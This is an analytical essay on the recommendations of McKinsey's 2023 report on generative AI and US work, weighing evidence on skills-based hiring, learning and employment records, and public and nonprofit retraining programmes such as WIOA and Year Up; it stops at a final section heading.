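# What Kweilin Ellingrud's 2023 McKinsey report on generative AI and work asked of employers and policymakers

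## What did the report ask employers and policymakers to do?

*Generative AI and the future of work in America* (2023) is mostly a forecast of how the mix of jobs in the United States may change by 2030. Its recommendations come at the end of the executive summary and in the fifth and last chapter. The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, produced the report with the firm's Center for Government and published it in July 2023. Kweilin Ellingrud, the first of its seven authors, was a senior partner in Minneapolis, a director of the institute and one of six people who led the research. The other authors, in alphabetical order, are Michael Chui, Gurneet Singh Dandona, Paige Hasebe, Anu Madgavkar, Saurabh Sanghvi and Olivia White.

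According to the institute, McKinsey's partners pay for all of its work, and no business or government commissions any of it. But the partners earn their living by advising companies and governments, the same groups that the proposals address.

### The forecast behind the proposals

The report's central figure is the number of occupational transitions, which are moves workers make to a different occupation because demand for their present one is shrinking. For example, an administrative assistant makes a transition by becoming a computer systems analyst, but not by taking the same job at another company. Ellingrud and colleagues could not trace individual workers, so they estimated 8.6 million transitions for 2019 to 2022 by adding up the net job losses in each shrinking occupation and subtracting retirements. For 2022 to 2030, they projected demand for each occupation and expected another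 11.8 million transitions.

Almost 80 per cent of those transitions, some 9.4 million, fall on people who earn less than $38,200 a year. Workers without a bachelor's degree account for 8.9 million, about three-quarters. The proposals therefore focus on degree requirements and basic access to training, although Ellingrud and her colleagues expected generative AI to speed up automation most for lawyers.

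The report does not forecast total employment. It takes overall job growth from projections by the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics, which assume full employment in 2030, and models only how the jobs divide among occupations. The model therefore assumes that a job exists for every worker who leaves a shrinking occupation, and the report's proposals address whether those workers can get the available jobs.

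McKinsey's midpoint estimate was that machines would take over 29.5 per cent of working hours by 2030, compared with 21.5 per cent without generative AI. A footnote gives the range as 3.7 to 55.3 per cent. On the summary page, this became "up to 30 percent", which makes the midpoint look like a maximum. The figure of 11.8 million transitions is based on the same midpoint, and McKinsey gave no count for either end of the range. McKinsey also estimates the share of hours that existing technology could automate in principle, whether or not employers adopt it. That share was 62 per cent in the 2023 report and about 57 per cent in its November 2025 report, *Agents, robots, and us*. The technology improved in between, so the drop probably reflects a change of method.

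Generative AI is not the main cause of the job transitions in the report's forecast. In McKinsey's *Generative AI*, a podcast episode with Ellingrud, Sanghvi said that older technologies such as robots and fast-food kiosks affected the findings more than the recent increase from generative AI. The forecast also includes the effects of online shopping, an ageing population and federal spending on infrastructure and clean energy. Confino (2023), however, told Fortune readers in *Generative A.I. will upend the workforce, McKinsey says* that generative AI would force 12 million workers to look for jobs in new fields.

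### From shrinking jobs to new hiring practices

The report's argument starts with four groups of occupations that Ellingrud and colleagues expected to account for about 84 per cent of all the occupational transitions: 4.7 million out of office support, 2.7 million out of customer service and sales, 1.4 million out of production work and 1.2 million out of food services.

The report projected that the jobs added would, on average, pay better than the jobs lost. It expected demand to rise by 30 per cent for health workers and 23 per cent for science and technology professionals. The best-paid fifth of jobs would gain 3.8 million positions, while the two worst-paid fifths would lose 1.1 million. Care work is a large exception, because home health aides and nursing assistants are among the fastest-growing occupations and among the lowest paid. The authors thought employers would have to improve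 those jobs to fill them.

Many workers in the shrinking occupational groups cannot easily move into the growing ones. Some lack the skills, while others have them or could learn them but are rejected by employers because they don't have a degree or a matching job title. About 73 per cent of science and technology professionals hold a bachelor's degree, compared with 28 per cent of office support workers. To show that people can learn more than employers assume, *Generative AI and the future of work in America* cited an earlier McKinsey Global Institute study of job histories, in which more than half of all moves involved a substantial share of new skills. That is encouraging, but the finding covers only people whom an employer chose to hire, so it doesn't show how many rejected applicants would have managed equally well.

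Ellingrud and her coauthors concluded that employers must choose candidates by what they can do or learn, which is called skills-based hiring. They also said the country must train far more workers for different occupations, which is called reskilling.

The weakest part of the argument is that workers will move into better-paid jobs. This movement is an input to the model, which, according to a chart note, "assumes workers move to jobs in higher-wage quintiles" when their own wage band has too few jobs. Recent data only partly support the assumption. Occupations paying over $57,000 a year added about 3.5 million jobs between 2019 and 2022, but the researchers could not tell how many went to people moving up and how many to new entrants with more education. On the podcast, Sanghvi was much less careful, citing "real, hard evidence" that transitions were moving workers into higher-wage roles.

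### What the authors proposed

The table lists the main proposals from the executive summary and the last chapter. It includes the term "learning and employment record", which means a portable digital record of a worker's skills and how the worker gained them, in a form any employer can read.

| Who should act | What they should do | Example given | Cost, target or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Drop unnecessary degree requirements and judge candidates on transferable skills and capacity to learn | IBM, Hilton, Pennsylvania's state government | None |
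| Employers | Train their own staff and move them into growing roles | Walmart's Live Better U, which pays for tuition and books | None |
| Employers | Hire people with career gaps, including through paid "returnships" | JPMorgan Chase | None |
| Employers, nonprofits, local development agencies | Offer older workers flexible jobs and retraining | Unilever's U-Work, AARP's Back to Work 50+ | None |
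| Employers | Consider applicants with criminal records | JPMorgan Chase, Amazon, Homeboy Industries | None |
| Employers, local governments | Recruit rural residents and people with disabilities for remote jobs; secure good digital networks | No specific employer | None |
| Employers, cities, states, federal government | Expand affordable childcare | Childcare terms for federal infrastructure contractors | None |
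| Employers, colleges, unions, nonprofits, industry groups | Set up apprenticeships, paid internships and courses for jobs in demand | Generation, City University of New York | None |
| Schools and colleges | Prepare students for technical and health careers; raise completion rates | Million Girls Moonshot | None |
| Employers and policymakers | Set guidelines for responsible use of generative AI | An imaginary software developer and her company | None |
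| Not specified | Develop learning and employment records | None | None |
| Not specified | Create incentives to invest in training; expand job-matching help | Training programmes in the infrastructure law (no example for incentives) | None |

The last column has the same entry in every row, and the middle chapters do not change that. They cite large sums, such as $1.2 trillion for the 2021 infrastructure law and $280 billion for the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. But Congress had already passed those laws, and the sums are not estimates of what the report's proposals would cost. Chapter 4 says the country had "no time to lose" in setting up large-scale retraining, but gives no date or number of places.

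Chapter 3 contains the report's most detailed advice, a chart of two possible career moves. In one, an automotive technician on $46,970 a year becomes a wind turbine technician on $57,320. The chart lists the skills that carry over, such as troubleshooting, and the new ones to learn, such as using hydraulic and diagnostic tools. In the other, a building maintenance technician moves into installing heat pumps. An employer or a college could build a course from this chart. But neither worker comes from the four groups that account for most of the expected transitions. For those groups, the report gives brief examples (a waiter might become a delivery driver, or a bookkeeping clerk a database administrator) but no comparable list of skills.

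The report described Generation more fully than the other training schemes. This nonprofit works with employers to identify the skills new staff need, then teaches them to unemployed young people in courses of four to 12 weeks, with mentoring and job placement help. The report disclosed that McKinsey was among Generation's founders. It did not say how many people had completed the courses, what each place cost or how many graduates found work.

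### What employers can do alone, and what needs public money or law

Ellingrud and colleagues thought that individual companies could fill many of the gaps by changing how they hire and train. A company can drop degree requirements from its job postings, stop its screening software from rejecting people with gaps in their résumés, allow remote work where the job permits it, or fill vacancies with workers from its own declining departments. None of these changes needs legislation, but it is unclear whether they would get many more people hired.

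The report acknowledged that individual employers could not solve the childcare problem on a large enough scale, and noted that attempts to secure federal funding for universal childcare had failed. No single company can fix rural internet access or the cost of college either. Training incentives are also beyond what one company can provide if they mean tax credits or subsidies, but the report did not specify what form they should take.

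Responsibility for training falls somewhere between employers and policymakers. A company that pays to train a worker may lose that worker to a competitor, so each company has a reason to let others do the training. To address this, the report proposed partnerships to spread the cost, but it did not suggest how employers, colleges and taxpayers should divide it. It also did not mention the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA), the main US law funding public job training and job-search help. This is a serious omission for policymakers, because WIOA is the obvious place to put more money or change the rules.

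### What Ellingrud said in person

On the podcast, Ellingrud said reskilling depends largely on individual companies doing it at scale, "not in the hundreds but in the thousands of workers". This is the closest she came to setting a target, and it is a rough one. If each company retrained 5,000 people, for example, covering all 11.8 million transitions would take about 2,360 companies.

On the podcast, Ellingrud also suggested public–private partnerships between the federal government and educational institutions. This gave government a more direct role than the report did. The coalition described in chapter 5 of the report consists of employers, educational institutions, nonprofits, unions and industry groups. Ellingrud favoured programmes that start from a worker's present job, such as customer service, and identify better-paid careers that use the same skills. Sanghvi added that promoting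 from within would probably cost a company far less than hiring outsiders.

A month after the report, Chui, Ellingrud and Padhi (2023) repeated its case in a Fortune article, *Will generative A.I. be good for U.S. workers?* They urged companies to invest in programmes that let people earn while they learn, and to recruit retirees, rural workers and people with disabilities. They also wrote that the United States "must invest in re-training and education", but again did not say how much. Fortune disclosed below the article that McKinsey was a partner of its Global Forum.

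Unlike the report, the article describes what McKinsey itself had done. The firm had doubled the number of schools where it recruited and was hiring more people through apprenticeships and coding boot camps. The article doesn't give the starting number of schools or the number of people hired. If the schools are universities, as is usual in consulting, recruiting at more of them mostly gives the firm a wider choice of graduates. Hiring through apprenticeships and boot camps is closer to what McKinsey was asking of others.

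### The labour shortage that was meant to push employers

As a reason for employers to do this, Ellingrud and her colleagues pointed to the recovery from the pandemic, when a shortage of workers forced many companies to consider unusual candidates and train them. In spring 2023, about ten million jobs were vacant. They thought the shortage could continue as baby boomers retired, but called this an open question and warned that employers' new openness might not last. Ellingrud was more confident on the podcast, where she said that there were two openings for every unemployed person and that the labor market would stay tight, though not quite as tight as a year earlier.

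That ratio has since roughly halved. The number of unemployed people per job opening has stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 since April 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *There was 1.0 unemployed person per job opening in May 2026* (2026). The Bureau's figure for June 2026 was again 1.0, with 7.1 million unemployed people and 7.4 million openings. More recent counts suggest a slightly tighter market. Openings rose to 7.7 million in October, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026), and Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts the number of unemployed people at 6.9 million in November. Together, these counts give about 1.1 openings per unemployed person.

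The report's concern about the supply of workers was justified. The share of adults working or looking for work fell from 62.6 per cent in May 2023 to 61.8 per cent in November 2026. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year, and quoted the economist Carl Weinberg, who thinks the economy is at or near full employment and has few idle people left to hire.

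Employers are competing less for workers than they did in 2022. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, and hourly wages had risen 3 per cent over the year while prices rose 3.7 per cent. Americans quit 51 million jobs in 2022, about 4.3 million a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) shows 3.4 million in September 2026. A company that can fill its vacancies while real wages fall has less reason to rethink whom it interviews. Workers in shrinking occupations still need just as much help, so more of it has to come from public funding and law, where the report's proposals were least developed.

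It also matters which industries have vacancies. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, found that finance and insurance added 162,000 openings in October, and professional and business services added 108,000. In November, leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and retail lost 6,000. An insurer short of staff could retrain cashiers and waiters, as Ellingrud and her co-authors hoped, or hire from another insurer.

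## Does dropping degree requirements get more people without degrees hired?

An insurer that requires a bachelor's degree turns away most cashiers before anyone considers what they can do. Ellingrud and colleagues wanted employers to drop needless degree requirements and look instead at capacity to learn, intrinsic capabilities and transferable skills. They did not explain how to measure someone's capacity to learn or how to tell which degree requirements are needless.

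Ellingrud and her co-authors gave as examples IBM, Hilton and Pennsylvania, which had dropped the degree requirement for more than 90 per cent of state government jobs. They also mentioned "tear the paper ceiling", an advertising campaign sponsored by the nonprofit Opportunity@Work. It promotes workers "skilled through alternative routes" (STARs), who have no bachelor's degree but learned their skills in the military, at a community college or on the job, for example. Ellingrud and her co-authors did not report how many more people without degrees any of these employers had hired.

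One way to find needless degree requirements is to compare the qualifications in job ads with those of people already doing the job. Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024) did this in *Skills-Based Hiring* for Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. For example, employers asked for a degree in 76 per cent of ads for logisticians, but only 46 per cent of working logisticians had one.

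### Why managers go on using degrees

A degree is an easy signal for employers to use. The applicant has already paid for it, checking it takes little time, and finishing it takes some persistence and basic skill. In the theory of signalling that the economist Michael Spence set out in 1973, a degree is informative if capable people can earn one more easily than others, even if the course taught them nothing that the job requires.

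Judging applicants' skills directly takes more work than checking for a degree, because someone has to design a test or read unfamiliar CVs closely. In *Tearing the Paper Ceiling*, Heck, Corcoran de Castillo and colleagues (2024) argue that busy employers use degrees to avoid this work.

Skills are just as hard to judge after an employer deletes the degree requirement from a job ad. If 100 people apply, 40 of them graduates, and the manager has time to interview five, the manager can still interview only graduates without breaking any rule. Sigelman and colleagues point out that managers compare applicants with one another and are under pressure to fill an expensive vacancy quickly.

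Jennifer Cecere, who works on hiring reform for Colorado's state government, told Heck and colleagues that "some hiring managers love degrees because it's a simple check the box requirement". When her department asked managers to think about skills, they often listed previous job titles, which created another barrier.

### Hiring at large firms

Sigelman and colleagues tested whether employers hired more people without degrees after dropping degree requirements from their job ads. They identified about 770,000 roles in 316 million online job ads, defining a role as one occupation at one large employer. Employers dropped the degree requirement for about 27,000 of these roles between 2014 and 2023. For about 11,300 roles, the researchers could use online career histories to see whom the employer hired for at least a year before the change and a year after.

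In roles that dropped the degree requirement, the share of hires without a degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points, and graduates still got more than half of the jobs. Only 3.6 per cent of all roles had dropped the requirement, so the gain across all roles was 0.035 × 0.036, or about 0.126 percentage points. The paper gives 0.14, which does not match its own figures. With 77 million hires a year, a gain of 0.126 points is about 97,000 people, or one hire in 790. The estimate assumes that small employers behave like the large ones in the sample.

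McKinsey's forecast works out to about 1.1 million transitions a year for people without bachelor's degrees. Even if all 97,000 extra hires were people leaving shrinking occupations, they would account for less than a tenth of those transitions.

The total is small partly because few employers changed their ads. About 47 per cent of the roles required at least a bachelor's degree when the researchers first observed them, and only about one in 13 of those later dropped the requirement. Results also varied greatly among the firms that did drop it:

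| Share of firms | Hiring after the ads changed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 37 per cent | Lasting increase in hires without degrees, averaging 18 per cent | Walmart, Apple, General Motors, State of Minnesota |
| 45 per cent | Little or no change | Amazon, Bank of America, Oracle, Lockheed Martin |
| 18 per cent | Early increase, then a return to the old pattern | Nike, Uber, Delta Air Lines, Commonwealth of Massachusetts |

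The firms in the middle row started with a somewhat larger share of hires without degrees, so they may have had fewer suitable people left to find. Sigelman and his co-authors did not name IBM, Hilton or Pennsylvania among the employers in any group.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the 3.5-point rise came from the new ads, because the study covers the labour shortage of 2021 and 2022, when employers might have hired more people without degrees anyway. The appendix mentions a comparison with similar roles at similar firms, but the authors do not give the results for those roles or say whether they subtracted those results in calculating the 3.5 points.

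The findings on pay and retention have similar limits. Workers without degrees who moved into these roles earned about 25 per cent more than before, or $12,400 a year. But the researchers estimated pay from salary surveys and job ads, and people often change jobs to earn more, whatever the hiring policy. At the firms that did change their hiring, 58 per cent of hires without degrees were still there after two years, compared with 48 per cent of graduates. They may have stayed because the job suited them, or because other employers still wanted a degree. Either way, the employer spends less on replacing them.

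### State governments

In March 2022, Maryland became the first of 25 states to commit to removing unnecessary degree requirements from state jobs. Heck and colleagues studied more than 1.4 million job ads from these states, posted between 2015 and 2024. They estimated that the chance of an ad requiring a degree fell by 2.5 to 3.1 percentage points with each year after a state's commitment, allowing for differences between states, occupations and calendar years. When they weighted the ads to match each state's mix of jobs, the estimated fall was about 5 points a year.

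The method assumes that the timing of each state's commitment was random, which is doubtful. Colorado was the second state to act, but it had been experimenting with skills-based hiring since 2019, so its job ads might have changed even without the governor's order. Degree requirements also became slightly rarer in states that made no commitment, though the change there was much weaker.

In the year after the commitment, 67.6 per cent of ads for middle- and high-wage jobs in the first 18 states were open to people without degrees, compared with an expected 63.3 per cent. The paper gives the rise as 3.3 points, but the difference is 4.3 points, or about 3,950 extra openings. The share rose most in software development, from 47.2 to 76.5 per cent.

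Heck and colleagues measured job ads rather than hires. If state managers acted like the average firm in the 2024 study, 3,950 newly opened jobs would lead to only about 140 extra hires of people without degrees. States may do better, because government employers were particularly common among those that actually changed their hiring. However, only four of the 25 states set aside money for the work. States were still receiving basic guidance in October 2026, when Levinson (2026) reported on a new handbook in *Playbook offers states guidance for skills-based hiring in an ‘AI world’*.

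Three of the paper's four authors work for Opportunity@Work, which campaigns for these policies and helped Maryland and Massachusetts analyse their job ads; the fourth, Peter Blair, is at Harvard. The four still published a result unflattering to the group's campaign. In surveys between 2022 and 2024, more workers without degrees reported taking some positive step, such as describing themselves as STARs, but the share of employers taking such steps did not rise. About 77 per cent of employers said they had removed degree requirements or begun to, which is hard to reconcile with the job ads, where only a small minority of roles had changed.

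### What else employers have to change

Supporters of skills-based hiring reply that the successful 37 per cent of firms prove it works, provided employers also change how they screen and interview people and train managers. Sigelman and colleagues estimate that the overall gain would have been more than four times as large if every firm had changed as much as the top third. That would mean roughly 400,000 hires a year, about a third of the yearly transitions McKinsey expected among people without degrees.

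Rao, Weathers and Martin (2026) describe the extra work in *Credential Fluency*, a joint project of the Burning Glass Institute and OneTen, a coalition that promotes hiring people without four-year degrees. Martin also worked on the 2024 study. The three advise employers to add fields for certificates to their recruitment software, rewrite interviewers' criteria, revise pay bands that assume a degree, and track how the people they hire perform. A bill in Congress, the Advancing Skills-Based Hiring Act, aims to reduce the legal risk for employers that adopt these methods, according to *Four Markers of a National Push Toward a Skills-Based Talent Economy* by AACRAO, the professional association of American college registrars and admissions officers.

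Colorado has done much of this. The state budgeted $700,000, about $25 for each of its 28,000 jobs, and trained personnel staff and supervisors to identify skills and interview candidates about past behaviour. It also asks managers to list, on a new form, several kinds of experience that would meet each requirement. The share of job descriptions that accept experience in place of a degree rose from 31 to 48 per cent in the year to July 2024.

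But Colorado often replaced the degree requirement with a requirement for years of work in the field. This helps an experienced programmer who never went to college, but not a cashier who wants to become a programmer. McKinsey's forecast is about people who have to change occupation.

The supporters' explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. Sigelman and his co-authors did not record which firms had retrained managers or changed their interviews, and they wrote that the reasons for the differences needed more study. They also grouped the firms by their results. Hiring varies from year to year, so some firms probably ended up in the successful group by chance.

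### Certificates in place of degrees

Managers might rely less on degrees if they could quickly judge applicants by non-degree credentials, such as certificates, licences and badges. Rao and colleagues studied more than 1,000 large American employers and found that the share of hires with such a credential rose by 2 percentage points after firms dropped degree requirements. This does not mean that more people without degrees were hired, because graduates earn certificates too. Most firms deleted the degree requirement without asking for a credential instead. Firms that often asked for credentials in their job ads were no more likely to hire people who had them.

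Rao and her co-authors also misreport the 2024 study, writing that fewer than 4 per cent of ads without a degree requirement led to someone without a degree being hired. The study found that the share rose by 3.5 percentage points, from a level already above 40 per cent.

Managers have some reason to distrust credentials. More than 1.1 million are available in the United States, and only about one in eight meaningfully improves the holder's pay or career. The jobs where a credential most improves the chances of someone without a degree are mostly in computing, such as information security.

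Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, and asked which applicant they would interview. The jobs were office assistant, graphic designer and software engineer. Adding AI skills raised an applicant's chance of an interview by 8 to 15 percentage points. For most applicants, a certificate helped little more than claiming the skill, but a university certificate in AI raised the chances of office assistants without a university education by up to 25 points.

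The researchers assigned the skills at random, so the result does not simply reflect more capable people earning certificates. But the recruiters were choosing fictional candidates to interview, and a real manager might be more cautious about offering a job. Microsoft, which sells AI tools to offices, funded the study through its AI Economy Institute. Office support is the largest of the job groups McKinsey expects to shrink. A certificate may help someone compete for the remaining office jobs, but the experiment did not test whether it helps them move into a growing occupation.

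### Learning and employment records

Ellingrud and colleagues suggested another substitute for the degree, the digital learning and employment record. They called these records promising but "still in the early stages", citing the American Workforce Policy Advisory Board's *Learning and Employment Records* (2020), a white paper on pilots at IBM, Walmart and Salesforce.

The supply of digital credentials has since grown quickly. Pearson's platform Credly has issued more than 150 million, including 50 million in less than two years (Salivio, 2026, *Pearson Credly passes 150 million digital credentials*). But a badge usually covers only one skill or course, so it falls short of a full record, which would combine all of a worker's credentials, education and jobs.

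Several states are building systems for full records. In Alabama, people can store theirs on a state website, the Talent Triad, where employers look for staff. According to CC Daily's *Making LERs work for all Americans* (2025), training providers had submitted nearly 19,000 programmes, credentials and work-based learning places, and 1,628 credentials had passed the state's review of their value. California's Career Passport was still a plan in May 2026, when C2C's *Executive Summary Informing California Career Passport* (2026) described what it would offer. Alex Kaplan, a former IBM employee who advises AACRAO, told a House subcommittee that Arkansas and Kentucky were also building systems (Mott, 2025, *LERs Go on Record as AACRAO Advisor Testifies Before Congress*).

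Employers have been slower to use the records. 1EdTech develops technical standards for them and has members that sell the technology, so it has little reason to understate the technology's success. Yet its *New Reports Reveal Why Digital Credentials Haven’t Gone Mainstream* (2026) acknowledges that employers return to CVs and degrees when information about a credential is unclear, inconsistent or missing. Its July presentation, *Operationalizing the LER* (2026), identifies two common problems: some records never reach the software that employers use to sort applications, and others arrive but the manager cannot tell what they prove. Employers want evidence that the applicant has used the skill, and they want to know who checked it.

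## Can retraining and partnerships work at the scale the report called for?

Someone has to pay for training before a certificate or skills record can help. Ellingrud and colleagues wanted the country to expand programmes that already worked and offer paid internships and apprenticeships so that people could earn while they learned. They thought large employers might handle their own training, but wanted coalitions of employers, colleges and other groups to share the cost of training nationwide.

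### Who pays for skills that another firm can use

They favored spreading the cost because employers hesitate to train people who may then leave. How much this matters depends on the skill. A hospital that teaches a clerk its own billing system loses little to its rivals, because the knowledge is worth nothing elsewhere. But if the hospital spends $10,000 training a cashier to be a medical assistant, a clinic across town can avoid that expense and offer her higher pay. Training for a new occupation mostly teaches skills that many employers can use, so the problem is worst for the kind of training the report wanted most.

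Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed randomised trials of training aimed at particular industries. In an earlier version, they described transferable skills as "likely under-provided from poaching concerns", which would help explain why training in them pays off well.

A coalition reduces each employer's loss but does not remove it. If five employers split the $10,000, each risks only $2,000, but a sixth that paid nothing can still hire the medical assistant, so each member has a reason to drop out. A government can prevent this in two ways that the report did not propose. It can make employers contribute whether or not they train anyone, as Britain does with its apprenticeship levy on large employers, or it can pay for the courses out of taxes.

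Year Up, one of the schemes the report named, gets employers to pay in another way. It gives young adults six months of classes and then a six-month internship, often at a large company. The employer pays Year Up $16,700 for each intern, or about $16 an hour for full-time work, according to Social Programs That Work's *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*, a summary that describes Year Up despite its title. The employer gets the trainee's work before the trainee can leave, and can see who is worth hiring. Apprenticeships work on the same principle. The report mentioned Year Up's internships but not who pays for them.

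The report's other examples do less about poaching. The City University of New York revised its courses with advice from industry. This helps students learn what employers want, but students and taxpayers still pay most of the cost. The Rework America Alliance brings together employers, unions and community groups, but the report described no shared fund for training.

### 1.5 million transitions and 200,000 vouchers

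The forecast of 11.8 million transitions over eight years amounts to about 1.5 million a year. According to Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, the main public source of money for retraining is WIOA, whose programmes for adults and laid-off workers pay for about 200,000 training vouchers a year, at a total cost of $500 million. At one voucher per transition, that would cover about one in seven of the transitions forecast for each year.

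The comparison overstates the gap in some ways, because employers train many people at their own expense and some moves need no course. A waiter can start as a delivery driver within days. If only half of the transitions required a course, the vouchers would cover just over a quarter of them.

In other ways, the gap is larger than it looks. Many people who receive vouchers are not leaving a shrinking occupation. The average voucher is worth only $2,500, which might pay for a short truck-driving course but not for a nursing degree, and it does not replace a worker's wages during the course. The federal government spends about $25 billion a year on Pell Grants, its main grants for low-income students, which is 50 times what it spends on the vouchers.

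Choosing a course is also difficult because voucher holders face more than 75,000 programmes, with no comparable data on how well each one works. Very little WIOA training came close to "earn while you learn". In 2023–24, less than 10 per cent of it was paid on-the-job training, and only 2 per cent was apprenticeships.

### What happens to people who use the public system

Jacobs and Canedy analysed more than 23 million periods of participation in WIOA programmes, mostly between 2017 and 2023. Only about 5 per cent of these periods included any training. The rest involved lighter help, such as job matching and career advice.

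To measure success, they built an index that runs from –1 to 1. Half of it is the change in a person's pay, which they put on a common scale. A quarter is the change in how much of the person's work consists of routine mental tasks, such as data entry, and a quarter is the same for routine manual tasks. They chose routine work because computers and robots had mostly replaced that kind of work in the years they studied. In symbols, with W for the change in pay and C and M for the changes in routine mental and manual work, the index is:

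0.5W − 0.25C − 0.25M

A person whose pay and tasks stay the same scores zero. Someone whose pay rises by 0.2 on the scale, with no change in tasks, scores 0.1.

The median score was 0.01, so the typical participant ended up about where they had started. About 45 per cent returned to the same industry and 27 per cent to the same occupation. Jacobs and Canedy concluded that WIOA rarely moves people into work that is safer from automation. Nearly three-quarters of participants did change occupation, which McKinsey's forecast requires people to do, but finding a better occupation was harder.

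Among people who received training, 61 per cent had a positive score, only slightly more than the 58 per cent among those who did not. The figure was 71 per cent for both apprenticeships and courses customised to an employer's needs. When the researchers compared trainees with similar people who had no training, training lowered the index by 0.009, while apprenticeships raised it by 0.038.

The apprenticeship result is encouraging but is based on 1,483 matched pairs. Apprentices were younger than other participants, averaging 28 years old compared with 37, and more of them already had a job when they entered the programme. Matching did not fully remove such differences. Employers also choose their apprentices, and may pick people who would have done well anyway.

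More seriously, only about 1 per cent of the records contain the job codes and wages that the main index needs, and judging by the state figures, more than a third of those come from Mississippi. The researchers weighted the records to correct for differences in age, race, education and other characteristics, but not state. They also had to leave out people with no recorded earnings after the programme, who probably did worst, so the real results may be less favourable.

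Jacobs and Canedy also misdescribe trainees' new jobs. They call a rise of 0.06 in the manual score an improvement, but in their formula a rise means more routine work and lowers the index. The published totals fit the formula. On average, then, trainees moved into slightly more routine manual work, and their gains came entirely from pay. This makes sense because 16 per cent became truck drivers, by far the most common job after training.

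### A more hopeful study of the same system

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, reached a much more positive conclusion from similar federal records for 2012 to 2024. They studied workers from occupations in which AI could do many of the tasks. Training raised these workers' earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. The researchers attributed the gains mainly to moves into jobs less exposed to AI.

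Hyman and colleagues estimated these gains by pairing each trainee with someone who had asked for help but received only job-search assistance. In a version from August 2025, they required both people to have left the programme in the same year and to have come from the same broad group of occupations, with similar exposure to AI. They then chose the closest match on age, sex, education, location and other characteristics. They did not match on earnings, but the trainees and their matches had similar earnings beforehand, which makes the comparison more believable.

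The study is still not a randomised trial. Caseworkers help decide who gets training, which the researchers argue adds an element of chance, but caseworkers could bias the results if they favour applicants who seem likely to succeed. The August version followed people for only three quarters after the programme, and its main sample included only those with earnings in every quarter. Including people without steady work hardly changed the results.

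The two studies reach different conclusions partly because Hyman and his co-authors measured earnings in dollars, while Jacobs and Canedy used an index based half on pay and half on routine work. A customer service agent who becomes a truck driver may earn much more and face less competition from chatbots, but do more routine manual work. This move would be a clear success when measured by earnings, but the routine work would lower its score on the index.

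The comparison groups differ too. Most of Jacobs and Canedy's results compare people with themselves before the programme, and 95 per cent of them had no training. Hyman and colleagues compared trained people with untrained people in the same year. This may explain why 2022 and 2023 were among the worst years in the first study and among the best in the second. If untrained job seekers did badly in those years, participants' average results would fall, but the advantage of training would grow.

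The difference in methods does not explain everything, because Jacobs and Canedy also tried a matched comparison and found that training made almost no difference to the index. Hyman and colleagues' design is better for the narrower question of whether training raises pay. But their result applies to the people who now enter training, who earned about $40,000 a year on average. Co-author Karen Ni told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that these workers could have lost their jobs for any reason, such as an office closing, and that a fair number went back to the same type of job.

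In the August version, most of the gains came from the years when employers were shortest of staff. The researchers suggested that a course helps applicants more when firms have to consider people they would normally reject. If they are right, the same courses will probably raise earnings less in today's weaker labour market.

### The partnerships the report recommended

The evidence for Year Up is much stronger than for WIOA. Researchers randomly assigned 2,544 low-income people aged 18 to 24 at eight sites to the programme or a control group. In the seventh year, those offered a place earned $8,251 (30 per cent) more than the control group, and the gain showed no sign of fading. *Benefits that Last*, published by the federal Administration for Children and Families, put the benefit to society at $2.46 for every dollar spent. The McKinsey report did not mention the trial's seven-year results,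 which had come out a year earlier, in 2022.

A lottery decided who got a place, so the result can't be explained by Year Up picking people who would have succeeded anyway. But it applies only to the kind of people who entered the lottery. They had a high school diploma and were not in full-time work or education, and Year Up had judged them motivated and any personal problems manageable.

These conditions exclude many of the people in McKinsey's forecast. The group most likely to have to change occupation earned $30,800 to $38,200 a year, or roughly $590 to $735 a week. Year Up typically paid $150 a week during classes and $220 during the internship. That might be enough for a 20-year-old who lives with family, but probably not for a 45-year-old clerk with children and rent.

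Similar programmes raised earnings by 12 to 34 per cent across the trials that Katz and colleagues reviewed, mainly because people got into better-paid industries and occupations. These programmes also screened applicants before training them. One of them, WorkAdvance, cost $5,200 to $6,700 per person at four providers. The most experienced provider had large and consistent results, while another produced no gains. Expanding such programmes quickly could therefore weaken their results, because most new providers would have little experience.

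The table shows what each kind of training would cost if it covered every transition in the forecast. The amounts come from different years and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Type of training | Cost per person | Cost for 1.475 million people a year |
|---|---|---|
| WIOA voucher | $2,500 | $3.7 billion |
| WorkAdvance | $5,200 to $6,700 | $7.7 billion to $9.9 billion |
| Year Up, without the employers' share | $11,590 | $17.1 billion |
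| Year Up, full cost | $28,290 | $41.7 billion |

Not everyone would need a programme as expensive as Year Up, but the table shows how much depends on employers. Their payments cover 59 per cent of Year Up's cost, and at this scale they would have to provide nearly 1.5 million internships every year. Nonprofit money covers most of the rest. Arnold Ventures' *A unique workforce development program shows promise in reducing inequality* argues that a large expansion would need public money. Arnold Ventures is not a neutral source, since it is a foundation that pays for follow-up studies of Year Up and campaigns for more public funding of programmes with good evidence, but the figures support its argument.

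There is much less evidence for the two partnerships closest to McKinsey. The report's only source on Generation, the nonprofit that McKinsey helped to found, was Generation's own website. Generation's courses are much shorter than Year Up's, so Year Up's results are weak evidence of how well they work. The report gave no results for the Rework America Alliance, and where it recommended the alliance, it did not disclose that McKinsey had supplied the group with research on career moves. These ties are a reason to want independent evidence, though they do not mean that either scheme is ineffective. Such evidence is especially important because the report gave Generation a paragraph but gave only one sentence to a scheme with a large randomised trial.

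### What people should train for

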